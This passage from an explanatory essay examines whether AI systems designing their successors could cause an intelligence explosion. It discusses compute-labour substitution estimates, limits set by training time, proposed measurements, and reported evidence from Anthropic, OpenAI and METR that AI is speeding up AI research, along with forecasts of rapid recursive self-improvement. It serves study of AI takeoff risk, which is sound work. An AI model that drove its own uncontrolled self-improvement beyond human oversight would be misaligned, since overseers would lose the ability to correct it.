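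With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which happens when buyers can readily substitute one input for another. If this estimate is right, compute would not hold back machine researchers, and whether an explosion followed would depend on r.

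Their second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when a necessity becomes more expensive. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking adds nothing without more large experiments.

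So the answer depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas at nearly full size. Both specifications are reasonable, and the data do not show which is right. Whitfill and Wu note, as a point against raw compute, that allowing for the size of training runs lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. If raw compute were the correct input, the estimate should not have changed.

The second version relies on weaker data. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the compute used for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs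 at 10%. A wrong fraction would not distort the results if it were equally wrong in every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The first result is also uncertain because it rests on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu report that compute and labour remained substitutes in all their checks, but the elasticity fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is just below 1, so in principle the pace of research has a ceiling. With equal weights on compute and labour, the ceiling would be about 325 times the original pace, which is far too high to reassure anyone who fears an explosion.

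### Smaller experiments and better use of compute

Even if ideas need testing at full size, machine researchers might find ways to do less of it. AI developers already run small experiments and extrapolate the results to large models. If a test at one thousandth of full size were accurate enough, the same compute would allow a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain of this kind would not remove the bottleneck, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To remove it, the gain would have to keep growing as the machines became better at extrapolation. A more intelligent designer might well achieve that, and Good expected theory to reduce the amount of experiment in this way.

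More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson count this among the ways around a shortage of compute. It helps less if experiments must match the size of the best models. An improvement that halves the compute needed for a given test also lets a laboratory train a model that is, in effect, twice as large on the compute it has. If the next test must also be twice as large, the laboratory can run no more tests than before.

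Compute might also limit how much a good algorithm is worth once somebody has found it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of the compute. With compute fixed at 100, capability rises as algorithms improve from 1 to 100, then stops at 10,000. Real algorithms are probably less extreme. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training brought a gain of about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones, which suggests that only part of the progress depends on scale.

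In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) treats compute as one example of a bottleneck in research. In his model, the effect of AI on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Greater intelligence directly raises productivity. It helps with the other two only if the machine can take over more of the work or find a way around whatever is scarce.

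### The time it takes to train a model

Even with plenty of compute, a new model takes time to train. The longest part of a design step at present is the main training run, which can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If no successor could appear in less than three months, there would be at most four design steps a year. Growth could still be very rapid, since four tenfold improvements multiply to a ten-thousandfold improvement. But the steps could not keep getting shorter, so any further acceleration would have to come from larger gains at each step.

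Developers can shorten the runs by using part of each software improvement for speed. Suppose each generation of researchers makes training four times as efficient, and the first run takes three months. If the developers use the whole gain to make the models more able, every run still takes three months and each model gets four times as much effective training as the last. If they instead make each run half as long as the one before, each model gets twice as much effective training as the last. The runs then take 3 months, 1½ months, 3 weeks and so on, and the whole series takes six months.

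The series assumes that the machines need no more than a few weeks, then days, then hours to run the experiments and produce each further fourfold improvement. At some point a run or test can't be shortened any further, and growth then settles into the steady exponential that Ord expects.

A laboratory can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Further training on particular tasks, better tools and better ways of dividing a problem among several copies all take less time than a new main training run. Chan and colleagues mention this approach but say it is unclear how much it can improve a model. They know of no direct evidence on how strongly training time would limit progress.

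### Data and experiments that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number for estimating r is how fast the leading models are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while learning all his other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never occurs in the 20% of his simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest 20%. AI companies could measure this rate on their own models. Cunningham and colleagues also ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because nobody can tell how fast research effort is growing without those shares.

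A company could test whether machine researchers face the same returns as people by setting human, machine and mixed teams to work on real training problems and recording what each achieves at several levels of spending. If the machines' gains flatten early, as Cunningham and Shetty's comparison with apple-picking suggests, an r taken from human history is too high. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the gains flatten at a different point when the machines are more capable, which would be the closest thing to a direct measurement of the returns to intelligence.

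Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the effect of compute by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

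However, doubling the amount of thinking is too small a change to tell the cases apart. In the formula with equal weights, it raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, and a manager guessing at the effect could easily miss the difference. A hundred times as much thinking roughly doubles output in the first case and multiplies it by about 30 in the second. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents on one problem while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

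Such a trial would still not show whether discoveries made on small models hold for large ones. Testing that would require trying improvements from small experiments at full size, which takes as much compute as the largest training runs, and only a handful of companies have that much. Those companies could test the limit on training time with less compute by recording how much each model improves after its main run and how soon those improvements stop.

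## What has happened when AI systems do AI research

No existing system meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but some now help design their successors. People can therefore begin to test whether machines can take over the design of machines and whether better designers bring faster improvement, both of which Good assumed.

Much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of how AI speeds up their own research. METR, an outside organization, wrote a third account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it worked at Anthropic's invitation and with Anthropic's data, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic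 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Writing the code

Programming is the part of AI research that AI systems have taken over most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

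Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the extra code represents. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every standard economic model he used implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. For example, suppose coding used to be half of the job, and research output is the square root of the product of coding and everything else. Eight times as much code, with no change in everything else, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

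In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought somewhat too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a true fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

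Controlled trials would be better evidence than polls, but they have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) described a trial in which developers had to do some tasks without AI. Developers tended to hold back the tasks they most wanted its help with, and one compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. As a result, the remaining tasks were not typical.

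By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026). This figure measures use rather than output, and a day of an agent's work is not necessarily worth a day of a researcher's. The company says its agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI could benefit from making its systems look powerful, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the same time of the dangers of this acceleration in AI research and called for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

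### Running the experiments

Agents also do well at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

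A more open-ended test concerned whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This weakness of small experiments could make compute a bottleneck.

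### Choosing what to try

Agents do worse at deciding what is worth trying. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. People are still better at picking important problems, knowing which results to believe and recognising when to give up on an approach.

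Anthropic has tried to measure one part of this judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with what the person had done. It judged the suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This suggests that newer models are better at this than older ones. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments when the person had gone wrong.

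Anthropic doubts that Claude's weakness at choosing research goals will slow progress much. It argues that most advances in AI are incremental, with people making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that great new ideas come years apart. If Claude does nearly all the routine work, each researcher can direct far more of it, even if Claude never learns which problems matter.

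How much it helps to test more ideas depends on how good the additional ideas are. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But people usually try their most promising ideas first, so the extra ones are likely to be worse on average. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader described a similar experience with product ideas. Faster coding let the team test more of them, but it found good ones about as often as before.

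### How much faster the models improve

Faster programming matters to Good's argument only if better machines arrive sooner. METR tried to measure directly whether they do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not test those models themselves.

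METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of test-task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

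The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic had also made rather slow progress before late 2025, which makes its old pace easy to double. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

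METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the estimate implies that Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Other causes probably mattered more at first. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest, and the company's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

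Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material that METR saw but could not describe. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding, which may be the assessment's most important one on how far thinking can replace compute.

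METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the threshold at which Anthropic had promised to treat acceleration as an early warning.

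This gives the returns premise some support. Better AI became part of the design team, and improvement sped up at about the same time, mostly because of AI, according to an insider's view of the data. However, the "designer" here is a company full of people with better tools, and the evidence covers one company for one year, on tasks that a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

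### A speed-up that lasts and a speed-up that grows

An intelligence explosion needs more than one doubling of the pace, because AI research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose that before AI began to help, research effort and the efficiency of AI software both tripled every year, so that r is 1, and that doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. AI then multiplies the research effort by some factor. The table shows three ways that factor might change and what happens to software in each case, with progress measured in years at the old pace.

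| AI's help | Factor at the start, after 1 year and after 2 years | Progress in the first, second and third years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives once and stays the same | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 1.2, 1.1 |
| Triples every year | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Grows ever faster | 1.4, 8, 450 | 2, 4, 8 |

All three cases produce two years' worth of progress in the first year. In the top row, the AI tools never improve. Software progress starts at four times the old pace but is nearly back to the old pace by the third year, because the easy improvements are used up sooner. In the middle row, AI has to become three times as helpful every year to keep progress at twice the old pace. Only the bottom row resembles an explosion, and it requires AI's help to grow enormously within two years.

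Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, uses similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to estimate how much AI must already be helping. She starts with the doubled pace of overall progress. Training compute did not grow any faster, so the whole increase must come from better algorithms, which must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If that compute matters as much as their labour, their labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive (the square of 2 to 3). She raises this to about 10 times to account for the easy ideas researchers have since used up.

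Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's own figure depends heavily on the weight she gives to labour. If labour counts for a third of research and compute for two thirds, as the division of OpenAI's research budget suggests, the factor of 2 to 3 has to be cubed instead of squared. Researchers would then need to be 8 to 27 times as productive, even before any allowance for harder problems. Someone who finds that implausible has reason to think that AI contributed less to the doubling than METR supposes, or that the doubling is smaller than it looks.

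If Cotra is right, a lasting doubling is already a sign that AI's help keeps growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores of newer, unreleased models don't fit that description, which makes a lasting change in the trend more likely. This counts against the top row of the table, but the scores cover too short a period to separate the middle row from the bottom one. The doubling is also compatible with Naam's view that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

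Forecasters disagree about how soon the feedback could become the main driver of AI progress. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. It describes an intelligence explosion during 2027, driven by AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Mowshowitz estimates that the acceleration METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

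If compute and staff keep growing at their old rates, the pace of improvement over the next year or two should show which row of the table is closest to the truth. If AI's help was a one-time gain, progress will slow toward the old pace. If the pace stays at about double, that would mean AI is becoming more helpful just fast enough to offset the harder problems. If the feedback is compounding, the pace will rise to three or four times the old one and keep climbing with each new generation of models. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to date each model from when a company's own staff began to use it, test it on tasks that earlier models had not already mastered, and allow for any deliberate pauses.
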